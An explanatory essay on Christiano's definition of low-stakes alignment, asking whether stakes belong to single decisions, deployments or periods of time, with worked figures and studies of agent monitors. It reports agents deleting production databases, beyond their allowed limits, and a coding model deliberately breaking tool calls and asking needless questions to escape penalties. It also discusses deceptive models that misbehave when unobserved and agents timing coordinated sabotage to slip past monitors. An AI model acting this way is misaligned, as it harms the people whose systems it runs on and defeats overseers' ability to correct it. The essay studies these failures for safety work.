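# Whether the stakes of AI belong to single actions, to deployments or to periods of time

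## What "low-stakes" means in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users want. They call a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions by the AI matters much, and high-stakes if one or a few decisions could cause an unacceptable outcome. A developer can accept good behaviour on average when the stakes are low, but when they are high, the developer needs some reason to believe that the system will not fail badly even once.

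When a language model drafts emails that an employee reads before sending, the stakes are low. A bad draft wastes a minute of the employee's time, and the company may have to apologize for a mistake that slips through. The stakes are higher if the same model can change and delete files on the company's servers before anyone has read its commands. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had this kind of access to the live systems of PocketOS, a firm whose software handles bookings for car rental businesses. The agent deleted the firm's database and backups in nine seconds, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, described an earlier case in which an agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during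 a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that the PocketOS incident ended well, thanks to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. The stakes would have been lower if PocketOS had used the same model only for correspondence.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, proposed the standard definition in April 2021. On his definition, the stakes are low when no handful of the AI's decisions matters much and what counts is how the AI behaves on average, over stretches of time far longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain it. This excludes any situation in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, but still covers situations where harm builds up from many small steps.

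Christiano wanted the definition so that he could divide a hard problem into two parts. Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment (finding a training objective that captures what people want) from inner alignment (getting a model that pursues that objective), but he found the two hard to separate cleanly. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he explained that when he works on the outer half he sets aside "high stakes decisions, or fast acting catastrophes" and studies the difficulties that remain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar division in 2022. In one of its two simplified problems, the stakes are low but humans struggle to judge the AI's behaviour. In the other, decisions can be catastrophic but humans can judge the behaviour easily, though perhaps too slowly to check everything.

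### The definition in symbols

Suppose an AI receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and gives an output y[t] in response to each x[t]. T is the number of decisions in the whole run.

It is hard to put a value on a single decision because its consequences depend on what the AI does next. Christiano addresses this by defining U[t](y) as the expected value of the outcome if someone makes the AI give output y at step t and the AI is aligned at every later step. Later mistakes therefore do not count against decision t, and neither does damage that later good decisions would repair. Suppose an agent deletes a database. If a usable copy survives somewhere, an aligned agent would restore it, so the loss is a day or so of disruption. Otherwise, the loss is the value of the data.

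The harm bound ρ is the largest possible difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between two outputs at any step. For the email drafts, it is roughly the harm done by one embarrassing message. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, it could be most of the value of the business.

The stakes also depend on the correction delay k, which Christiano calls latency. Developers can train the AI on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k, so the AI makes about k decisions before it can learn from the first. Each decision can do at most ρ damage, so the AI can do at most ρk damage before it is corrected. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) count a deployment as low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

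Christiano's target for low-stakes alignment is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved over the same T decisions. The O stands for "at most some constant times", and most of the interest lies in the square root. Some invented figures help here. Say that a bad draft costs at most $20 and that the model writes 100 drafts before a lesson takes effect, so that ρk is $2,000. With the constant set to 1, the shortfall over a million drafts is at most $2 million, or $2 a draft. Over a hundred million drafts it is at most $20 million, which comes to 20 cents a draft. The total keeps rising while the average falls. (For short runs the bound is empty. T decisions can never lose more than ρT, and ρk√T improves on that only once T exceeds k², here 10,000 drafts.)

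For an agent that could ruin a small company with one command, the $20 might instead be $5 million, which would make ρk $500 million. The formula would still be valid, but it would no longer be reassuring, because a single bad decision could lose more than the agent would ever have earned.

The square root comes from online learning, the study of learners who must act while they learn. Its central quantity is regret, which *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) defines as the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Online gradient descent adjusts the learner slightly after every round. Over T rounds, it keeps regret proportional to √T when the losses are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with every local minimum also a global minimum. As T grows, the learner's average loss therefore approaches that of the best fixed choice.

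Christiano's argument is that the shortfall of an imperfectly aligned AI is a regret of the same kind. Take k = 1, and let y*[t] be the output an aligned model would give. Since U[t] already assumes alignment from step t + 1 onwards, U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]). The gap between a fully aligned run and the actual one therefore breaks up into a sum with one term for each decision:

U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])

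No term is larger than ρ. The bound would follow if the losses were convex and developers could train on a signal that matched U[t] in expectation.

Neither condition holds for real systems. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so nobody can prove the bound for them. Christiano responds that whatever stops training from finding the best network should handicap aligned and misaligned models alike, which is plausible but remains a heuristic. The signal is the bigger worry, because developers cannot compute U[t] when some consequences take years to appear. Buhl and colleagues account for this by adding a term to the bound, which becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T) if good play in their training game still leaves mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases. The new term grows in proportion to T, so averaging over a longer run does not shrink it. In the email example, with ε′ at 1 percent, the guarantee can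 never be better than 20 cents a draft, however long the model runs.

### What online training can fix

Online training means continuing to train a model on its own recent decisions while it is in use. It is a remedy for distribution shift, the mismatch between the situations in a model's training and those it encounters afterwards. A model may handle a new kind of request badly at first, but it adapts if developers keep adding those cases to its training. When the stakes are low, the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm, so developers don't need to foresee every tricky case. Christiano told Filan that constant retraining seems to be enough, given a good reward function and decisions of sufficiently low stakes.

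The company behind Cursor does something close to this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop in which engineers serve a version of the model, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust the weights, test for regressions and release the result, as often as every five hours. The correction delay is short in hours, but k measures it in decisions, and that number must be very large because each cycle draws on billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

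Composer also shows how much depends on the reward signal. At first, the engineers threw out examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on purpose when a task looked likely to fail, since this let it escape the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. More training on the same rewards would have made both habits worse, so people had to notice them and change the rewards. They had time because a broken tool call or a needless question does a programmer very little harm.

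When the stakes are high, developers don't have time to correct failures through further training. Redwood Research pointed out that even with a perfect reward function and perfect behaviour at every training step, a model could still misbehave between updates, while it is acting in the world. A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims could look for signs that it is not in training and misbehave then. Failures that involve no deception can also cause serious harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model may give only safe responses in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information in one of billions of requests. Developers can use that rare response in the next round of training if the stakes are low, but in a high-stakes setting it may be catastrophic.

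*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), the paper from a Redwood project, therefore sets a different goal, which is to avoid even a single catastrophic failure while the system is in use. The team used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued stories, and a second model, a classifier, filtered out continuations in which someone was injured. Even before any special training, the filter let an injury through in only an estimated 0.003 percent of cases on ordinary stories. Yet contractors with software tools for rewriting the text could find a failure every 13 minutes, so the problem was further from solved than the average suggested. After the team trained the classifier on thousands of such failures, the contractors needed 26 minutes to find one. Redwood Research later called the tone of its first announcement too positive, which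 seems fair.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Ordinary regret adds up payoffs, so a few terrible rounds have little effect on a long average. Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply the payoffs instead. Each payoff is the chance of getting through one round without catastrophe, so the product is the chance of getting through them all. An AI with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster per decision has a very high average payoff, but only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without disaster.

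Trial and error does not work under that measure, so Plaut and colleagues let the AI ask a mentor before it acts. Even this fails in general, because an AI that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their algorithm works when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and carries over between similar situations. It relies on help before a decision, whereas online training relies on correction afterwards.

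The UK AI Security Institute took a similar view of the limits of online training in its 2025 alignment research agenda. It proposes online training to counter dishonesty that arises after training, but does not consider it a complete solution where one dishonest output could cause serious harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further, treating worst-case outcomes as the concern of alignment in general and leaving average performance to mainstream AI research. Christiano's low-stakes setting is an exception, because it is an alignment problem for which average performance is the right measure.

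### Three bearers in one formula

Christiano's definition of "low-stakes" applies to situations, and he and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the assumption is about the environment, not the AI system. This doesn't settle how much of the environment to consider, and the bound ρk√T combines quantities that belong to different parts of it.

The harm bound ρ applies to a single decision, since it compares two outputs the AI could give at one moment. Its size depends on what counts as one output, because a single tool call can do less harm than a task that takes an afternoon. Buhl and colleagues list what should count as an action as an open question.

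The correction delay k is a property of a deployment. Two companies can run identical copies of a model with different values of k if one retrains it every few hours and the other leaves it unchanged for half a year. Traffic also matters because k is measured in decisions, so a company that runs ten times as many copies on the same retraining schedule has ten times the k.

Time enters through T, the length of the run, and through the index on U[t], which allows the same output to have different consequences at different steps as the world changes. For example, a command that shuts down a power station for an hour is a nuisance in a mild spring but may kill people in a cold wartime winter. Because ρ is the maximum over all steps, the worst step sets the bound for the whole run, and a developer who computes ρ in a quiet year may get a value that is too low.

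Should stakes be assigned to single decisions, to deployments or to periods of time? And how does that choice affect which models count as safe and what their developers must show before using them?

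## Counting stakes per decision

A single decision is the smallest thing that can have stakes. Its stakes are the largest difference in expected value between any two outputs the AI could give at that moment, assuming the AI is aligned from the next step onwards. The harm bound ρ is the highest stakes of any decision in the run.

Suppose an agent looks after a database worth $1 million to its owner (the figures are invented). The agent can delete the database or its only backup, but not both in one decision. Suppose also that it is aligned in every later decision. If it deletes the backup, it then makes a new one for about $50. If it deletes the database, it then restores the data from the backup, and the owner loses $5,000 of business in the meantime. The stakes of this decision are therefore about $5,000, even though the agent has permission to delete both copies.

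### Which step bears the charge

Now suppose the agent deletes both copies, starting with the backup. The first deletion costs $50 and the second costs $999,950, because no copy is left. If the agent starts with the database instead, the first deletion costs $5,000 and the second costs $995,000. The total is $1,000,000 either way, and the second deletion accounts for almost all of it.

The same goes for any preparatory step that does harm only if a misaligned step follows. The definition assumes that none will, so it gives the preparation a low score and counts the harm against the step that completes it. This works well for adding up the losses of a whole run, as Christiano needs to do, because it counts every loss once. But it is a strange way to assign blame, because anyone investigating the lost database would want to know why the agent had deleted the backup first.

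A preparatory action can still score high if later good behaviour cannot undo it. An agent that emails an administrator's password to a stranger may be perfectly aligned from then on and try to change the password, but the stranger may use it first. Only the AI's own later behaviour is assumed to be aligned, so the score includes what other people are likely to do.

Designers of safety monitors often assign stakes to preparatory steps as well. The step-by-step judge in *AgentDoG2* (2026) is instructed to count an action as unsafe if, among other things, it "meaningfully advances harm", which would probably cover deleting the backup. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of simulated agent runs for testing monitors, marks the first visible sign of risk in each run and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. Christiano's account places the stakes at or near that turn, but a monitor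 that waits until then has very little time to step in.

Low-scoring preparation can also mislead a developer who is estimating ρ. Deleting the backup raised the stakes of the next decision from $5,000 to almost $1 million. ρ is a maximum over all steps, so it should cover situations the AI could create through earlier bad decisions. A developer who scores only the decisions an agent faces on an ordinary day, with every backup in place, will estimate $5,000, which is too low by a factor of almost 200.

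### Rating a million tool calls

Nobody can calculate these differences for every action of a working agent, so researchers who rate real actions ask simpler questions, mainly whether the action can be undone.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other firms build products on its Claude models. A tool call is a model's request to run a command, send a message or do something else outside the conversation. Claude reviewed each call and its context, such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the action was reversible, what safeguards the agent had and whether a human was involved. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged these scores over groups of similar calls.

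Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The last figure is probably too high, because when the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but hardly ever missed it. Human involvement was less common in calls on highly complex tasks (67 percent) than in calls on the simplest ones (87 percent).

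Anthropic calls these numbers reassuring but warns that averages can hide the riskiest uses. In a sample of this size, 0.8 percent is still about 8,000 calls. The researchers could not tell live use from tests, so some of these calls may have had no real effect. They believe that many of the riskiest groups were security evaluations, including one in which agents planted backdoors to steal access keys.

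A more basic problem is that the 0.8 percent figure describes what agents chose to do, while the stakes of a decision depend on what they could have done. When an agent with full command-line access reads a file, the decision has high stakes even though the choice is harmless, because the agent could have deleted the file instead.

Rating tools by the most they can do gives a very different result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes by whether someone could reverse their effects, starting from each tool's broadest effect. It puts 115 tools, or 21 percent, in the least reversible class. This figure counts tools regardless of how often agents use them, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's count of calls, but it is conceptually closer to ρ.

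Reversibility is also only part of the stakes. A polite email to a customer cannot be unsent but is almost always harmless, and an outage that engineers can fix within a day may still be very expensive.

### What a call looks like without its context

Anthropic's raters saw what had come before each call, but they could not link separate requests into sessions and so could not follow how actions combined over time. Other rating schemes use even less context. For comparison with its own method, *POLAR* (2026) includes a critic that sees only the agent's field of work and the tool's name and arguments, and must answer "reversible" or "irreversible". In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) rated 177,436 published tools by how much decisions matter in the occupations the tools support. This makes it possible to follow the whole market, and Stein found that tools for acting on the world, rather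 than reading or analysing data, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. But a tool that grades students in bulk gets the same low rating whether the grades are for a weekly quiz or a final exam.

The same call can be harmless or disastrous depending on facts that do not appear in it. Uploading code is routine if the destination is the team's private repository and a leak if it is a public one. Default scores for each type of action cannot capture this difference. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, proposes default irreversibility scores that run from 0 for reading through 0.8 for sending an email to 1 for permanent deletion, and advises overriding them where backups or approval procedures change what people can undo.

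Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring the old state can cause harm. In their experiments, restoring an old copy of a file erased what a colleague had written since, and undoing the creation of a database table deleted a row that someone had added later. Their ratings were also hard to reproduce. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft ratings with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 matched, and 67 of Sufi's were higher. Many disagreements were about context, such as who might see a change and who could reverse it.

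Some harms come from a sequence of ordinary actions. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. Each step looks normal, but together they leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent through 40 simulated office and programming tasks and compared several monitors on 72 of the recorded runs. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 52.6 percent of the violations, and one that also saw the last three actions caught 57.9 percent. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read and the most powerful tool it had used caught 94.7 percent, with far fewer false alarms.

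The size of that gap is hard to trust, because the winning monitor used largely the same rules that Dhodapkar and Pishori used to label the runs. Those rules could not distinguish emails by their content, so a properly cleaned summary could count as a leak. Still, it would be surprising if memory made no difference.

Christiano's measure gives the leaked email a high score because it takes into account the state of the world when the AI acts, including the confidential text in the agent's draft. The leak is therefore a problem for the shortcut of rating "send an email" without asking what is in it, not for his measure.

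### What counts as one decision

A language model produces its output one token at a time, so the token is the smallest possible unit for counting stakes, but it is not a useful one. A model that has written half of a destructive command can still finish it harmlessly if it is aligned from the next token on. Nearly every token therefore has stakes close to zero, and the command's stakes fall on the last token, which submits it.

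Tool calls are a more natural unit, and most of the studies above use them. One could also count a whole session or task. The choice makes a large difference to how common high-stakes decisions seem to be. If irreversible actions made up 0.8 percent of calls and were spread evenly, a session of 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. (They are surely not spread evenly. Some agents send emails all day and others never do.)

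Suppose developers treat m consecutive steps as one decision. The merged decision can do at most as much harm as its m steps combined, so ρ grows by at most a factor of m. The correction delay k shrinks by a factor of m, because the AI now makes fewer decisions before it can learn from the first. Their product ρk, the most damage the AI can do before correction, stays about the same, as it should, since nothing about the AI has changed.

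However, a verdict based on ρ alone can change depending on whether a decision is a tool call or a whole task. For example, an agent might make 50 tool calls per task, each of which can waste up to $20, and its developers might correct it after 5,000 calls, or 100 tasks. If a decision is low-stakes when the company can lose less than $500 on it, then each call is low-stakes, but each task is not, because its 50 calls can waste up to $1,000.

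The product is stable only if the harm is spread over the steps. If instead one call in each task pays out a refund and can lose $20, and the other calls can lose nothing, the whole task can also lose only $20.

| | One decision is one tool call | One decision is one task of 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correction delay k | 5,000 | 100 |
| ρ if every call can lose $20 | $20 | $1,000 |
| ρk in that case | $100,000 | $100,000 |
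| ρ if one call per task can lose $20 | $20 | $20 |
| ρk in that case | $100,000 | $2,000 |

In the second case, the coarser unit gives the more accurate answer. Using the finer unit means multiplying the worst call's possible loss by all 5,000 calls, although only 100 can cause a loss. The same is true of the database example, where merging the two deletions raises ρ only from $999,950 to $1 million but halves k.

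There is a limit to merging. Once a single task takes as long as the correction delay, k is 1 and cannot fall any further, so longer tasks raise ρk. (Christiano's full bound, ρk√T, even shrinks by a factor of √m under merging, because the run now contains fewer decisions. No developer should take comfort from that.)

A sensible unit would be the stretch of work between two points at which a person could step in. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes an agent as planning, acting and observing in a loop until the task is done or it needs to check in with a human. Each command is a decision if a person approves every one, but when the agent works alone overnight, the whole night's work is closer to one decision, however many commands it runs.

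The agent should not be able to choose the unit for which stakes are counted, because it could then hide a dangerous operation inside a longer command or spread it over several harmless-looking ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for safety. The second model treats a chain of joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the second model evaluates what the program does.

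Splitting work among several agents raises the same problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that subagents can combine their actions into one that none of them has permission to perform alone. Claude Code's check therefore runs when one agent hands work to another and again when the results come back.

The unit also affects which safety tools look good. *StepGuard* (2026) reports tests in which a monitor called ShieldAgent correctly judged 76 percent of whole runs but only 61 percent of single steps. Another monitor, TS-Guard, correctly judged 72 percent of runs and 84 percent of steps. A company choosing between them would pick ShieldAgent if it tested on whole runs and TS-Guard if it tested on steps.

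### Knowing when to pause

The best reason to count stakes per decision is that an agent, or the person supervising it, can then tell when to pause. Assessing the whole deployment could have led PocketOS to restrict the agent's permissions, but it could not have shown which of the agent's many commands needed review before running. A score for each decision can show this while there is still time to ask.

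Developers already give their models instructions that only make sense if some decisions within a task matter more than others. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request, but also lists needless check-ins among the faults to avoid. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask questions where appropriate.

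Asking users to approve every action does not work, because they stop reading the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests to run single commands but reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the rejections suggest that they read them.

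The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The first figure may understate how often a careful engineer would refuse, because the testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a product to promote. But the testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that the number of prompts was part of the problem.

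Claude Code's automatic mode is designed to review only the decisions that need it. Claude can read files without review, and can also edit files inside the project, since version control lets people check and undo the edits. Most other actions go to the second model, which checks for commands that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems. In an early test, Anthropic found that this check blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary calls and missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

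A good approval rule for single decisions needs to take earlier ones into account. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where different rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval before any action that changes something would have stopped 18 of these attacks, while a rule that also tracked whether the agent had read data earlier in the session would have stopped all 29. All 11 extra attacks were stopped because the second rule treated web requests as a possible way for data to leak out, so the result depends heavily on that choice. Over the 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule required approval only nine more times than the first, 1,904 against 1,895.

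### Harm in a thousand small pieces

Christiano raised the most serious objection himself when he introduced the definition. In a world with so many safeguards that nobody can change anything important quickly, every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision by an AI would then matter much. Yet if people cannot understand what the AI is doing, a thousand small changes can still make things much worse.

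If each change destroys a tenth of a percent of the remaining value, 37 percent is left after a thousand changes. A supervisor who blocks only decisions that could destroy 1 percent or more would approve every one of them.

Christiano's definition is meant to cover such cases, so he does not regard this as a flaw in it. The objection is to the tempting further inference from "no decision matters much" to "the AI is safe".

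In the interview with Filan, Christiano describes how this could happen through delegation. People hand more and more work to AI systems, which he compares to 100 billion employees. If the systems prove untrustworthy, the result may be much worse than embezzlement, because by then they may control the means by which people could have replaced them. Eventually people can no longer undo the changes.

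Scoring by decision can give a very low score to a decision that makes later correction harder, because the definition treats k as a constant. The nine-hundredth act of delegation scores about as low as the first, since the score depends on what would happen if the AI were aligned from then on, and an aligned AI would give control back when people asked for it. But by then people may have no way to align the AI. The harm bound has hardly changed, while the correction delay has grown, perhaps without limit.

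*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and other social systems step by step, without any single transformative advance in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair reason to doubt that the process would run to its end, but it does not make decision scores any better at detecting the process if it occurs.

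Slow harm leaves time for retraining, since a thousand days is much longer than the few hours or months that developers need to update a model. But retraining helps only if somebody notices that the small changes are bad and can turn this into a training signal. Cursor's engineers could correct their coding model because they saw it making broken tool calls on purpose. In Christiano's scenario, people cannot tell good changes from bad ones, so more training on their judgements would leave the problem in place or make it worse.

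Another reply, which Christiano makes in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, is that people already live with countless decisions they do not understand. He would not know what was going on in an Amazon warehouse, but he trusts that it somehow delivers things, and he does not think that living in such a world is inherently bad. This seems right, and it narrows the objection, because a thousand incomprehensible decisions can all be good ones. However, people have reasons to trust the warehouse, such as the fact that parcels arrive and that managers lose their jobs if parcels don't. These are reasons to trust an organisation over time, and nobody could find them by inspecting a single decision.

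Monitors with a memory can catch a leak that builds up over several innocent steps, because their designers know what a leak looks like and because it ends in a recognisable act, such as an email to an outsider. *BraveGuard* (2026) extends this by training monitors on labelled runs, each judged as a whole, since the safety of an action may depend on what comes before and after it. But nobody has such labels for the slow decline that Christiano describes, and it may have no final act to block.

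The remaining option is to count the whole thousand-day process as one decision. Its stakes are then enormous, and ρ reflects the danger. But nobody can approve or refuse a "decision" that takes years and consists of everything an AI does in that time. People who want to prevent the harm have to ask how many copies of the AI are running, what those copies can access and how soon anyone could correct them.

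## Counting stakes per deployment

In 2021, Rohin Shah discussed Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* with him in the comments while preparing a newsletter summary of it. Shah liked the low-stakes assumption but doubted that it divided the alignment problem unusually cleanly, since one could also assume that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward function and study the remaining difficulties. He did see an advantage in Christiano's assumption, which concerns the environment, an input to the problem, rather than the AI system, an output.

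Christiano thought this might be the main reason he liked his version. Researchers who make assumptions about the AI system can easily assume away the hard part by accident. An assumption about the environment describes the problem a developer faces, and developers can't rely on it if their own training method creates high stakes. For example, a method that lets a model edit its own training data gives the model a way to do lasting damage, even if the model's job is harmless.

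He also conceded that the separation isn't perfect, because the utility function U in his definition depends on the training procedure. He did not explain how, but the definition suggests one way. U[t] measures how things turn out if the AI is aligned at every later step, and how much an aligned AI can repair depends on how capable its training has made it. If it could rebuild a deleted database from old emails and server logs, the deletion would do less harm. A developer could therefore lower the calculated stakes by assuming that a hypothetical aligned AI would be very good at repairs.

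If stakes depend mainly on the environment, nobody can call a model low-stakes before knowing where it will run and what it will be able to do there. It is therefore natural to assign stakes to the deployment. A deployment includes the model's surroundings and retraining schedule, and companies make decisions about deployments when they release a model or give it a new job.

### What sets a deployment's stakes

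The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control of an AI. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as power grids, financial systems or cloud computing platforms. Access covers the channels through which the AI can affect the world, including the internet, computing power and software tools. Permissions are what the AI is authorised to do, such as run code, move money or open accounts.

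Access and permissions are easy to confuse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, give the example of an AI that can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any. Another AI might have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so the permission is useless until it gets one. The stakes depend on what the AI is able to do, so a prohibition that nothing enforces shouldn't count for much. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database during a code freeze.

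Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and if the surrounding system is so complex, and leaves so little time to respond, that one failure is likely to set off others. The malfunction need not be more likely than in other deployments. Their candidates are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The stakes depend on the task as well as the sector, since an AI that only transcribes old documents for an army has little to do with the army's weapons. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

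The stakes of a deployment also depend on whose losses are counted. Stix and colleagues classify the deletion of a company's database as only a "deviation", because they reserve "loss of control" for events serious enough to appear in a national risk assessment. The company's owner would surely use a lower threshold. Anyone who calls a deployment low-stakes should therefore specify whose losses they are considering.

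These three features mostly affect ρ, the most harm one decision can do. The number of copies and the speed of correction, which together set k, matter just as much.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the simplest formula for the effect of scale, in which the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate. If a model fails once in a million queries, a test with 10,000 queries has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, but a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. Jones and colleagues point out that a test can miss failures that later appear in deployment even if its queries are perfectly representative of real ones.

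The formula is a first approximation that treats failures as independent. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. The average number of failures stays the same, but there may be none for a year and then 1,000 in an afternoon, which leaves developers much less time to react than if the failures were spread out.

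*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats how quickly developers can react as a major concern. It analyses an imaginary AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software, with safeguards pieced together from what real developers have published. In one scenario, staff order the agent to stop only after it has done the harm, because the warning sat in a queue or the decision had to go through too many people. The developers' published material also describes monitoring with a 30-minute delay. If an agent makes a tool call every six seconds (an invented figure), it makes 300 calls in that time, and 1,000 copies make 300,000.

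Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published documents name someone who may expand a deployment but nobody who may shrink it. They had no access to any company's internal operations, so they cannot say whether such gaps exist in practice. But a company that has to work out during an emergency who may restrict an agent will have a longer correction delay than its monitoring system suggests.

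### An agent in a sealed datacentre

In a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues give the most detailed argument that a particular deployment could be low-stakes. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. Their hypothetical system is a slightly superhuman model that helps an AI company with its own research. This is a hard example, because Stix and colleagues list AI research among their high-stakes settings. Buhl and colleagues try to lower the stakes by restricting how the company uses the model.

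The company runs two copies. One, the oracle, answers researchers' questions and helps them plan experiments. It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations, so it can do harm only by influencing people, for instance by persuading them to give it more access.

The other copy is an agent that does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, and it works on them for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human work. During that time it can use the datacentre's resources freely. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

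Developers train the model through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a third model that simulates human judgement decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. If the rules are good enough, honesty is the winning strategy, and training should make the model honest. The debates continue over every answer and action while the model is in use, and the developers retrain it on the results every k steps. The finished paper has to pass a stricter test, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

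Some mistakes will still get through. Buhl and colleagues write ε for the highest share of wrong actions they expect during use. To allow for some drift, they set it slightly above ε′, the share that remains when the model plays the debate game well. Nobody knows which mistakes the debates will miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every mistake is a deliberate step in a coordinated plan.

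Such a plan would need at least Z steps, where Z is the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. In the paper's worked example, the unacceptable outcome is sabotaged research, and the bad actions might be faking data or planting a bug in an experiment. The deployment is low-stakes if the agent cannot take Z bad actions before the reset.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, of which about 10 are bad because ε is 0.1 percent, and that sabotage requires 50 bad actions. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If mistakes occur independently, the chance of 50 or more in one run is less than one in a billion billion.

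That calculation fails if the agent can choose when to make its mistakes. An average of 0.1 percent over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs could take all 1,000 in the remaining one, 20 times as many as it needs. Retraining might not prevent this, because these are the mistakes that the debates fail to catch. The limit on ε therefore has to hold in every run.

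Z is also more useful here than ρ. If 49 bad actions have already corrupted the agent's results and the 50th submits the false paper, nearly all the harm counts against the 50th, because an aligned agent would have reported the problem instead. The same was true of the second deletion in the database example. ρ is then very large, and the deployment looks high-stakes when counted by decision. The deployment as a whole can still be low-stakes, because the agent will almost never reach the 50th bad action.

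Counting up to Z makes sense when harm arrives all at once. For harm that builds up gradually, Buhl and colleagues suggest the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T), in which the first term covers losses while the AI is still learning and the second covers the mistakes that training leaves behind. With the figures from the email example (ρ = $20, k = 100, ε′ = 1 percent), the two terms grow like this:

| Number of drafts (T) | Learning, ρk√T | Remaining mistakes, ρε′T | Total per draft |
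|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2 million | $0.2 million | $2.20 |
| 100 million | $20 million | $20 million | $0.40 |
| 10 billion | $200 million | $2 billion | $0.22 |

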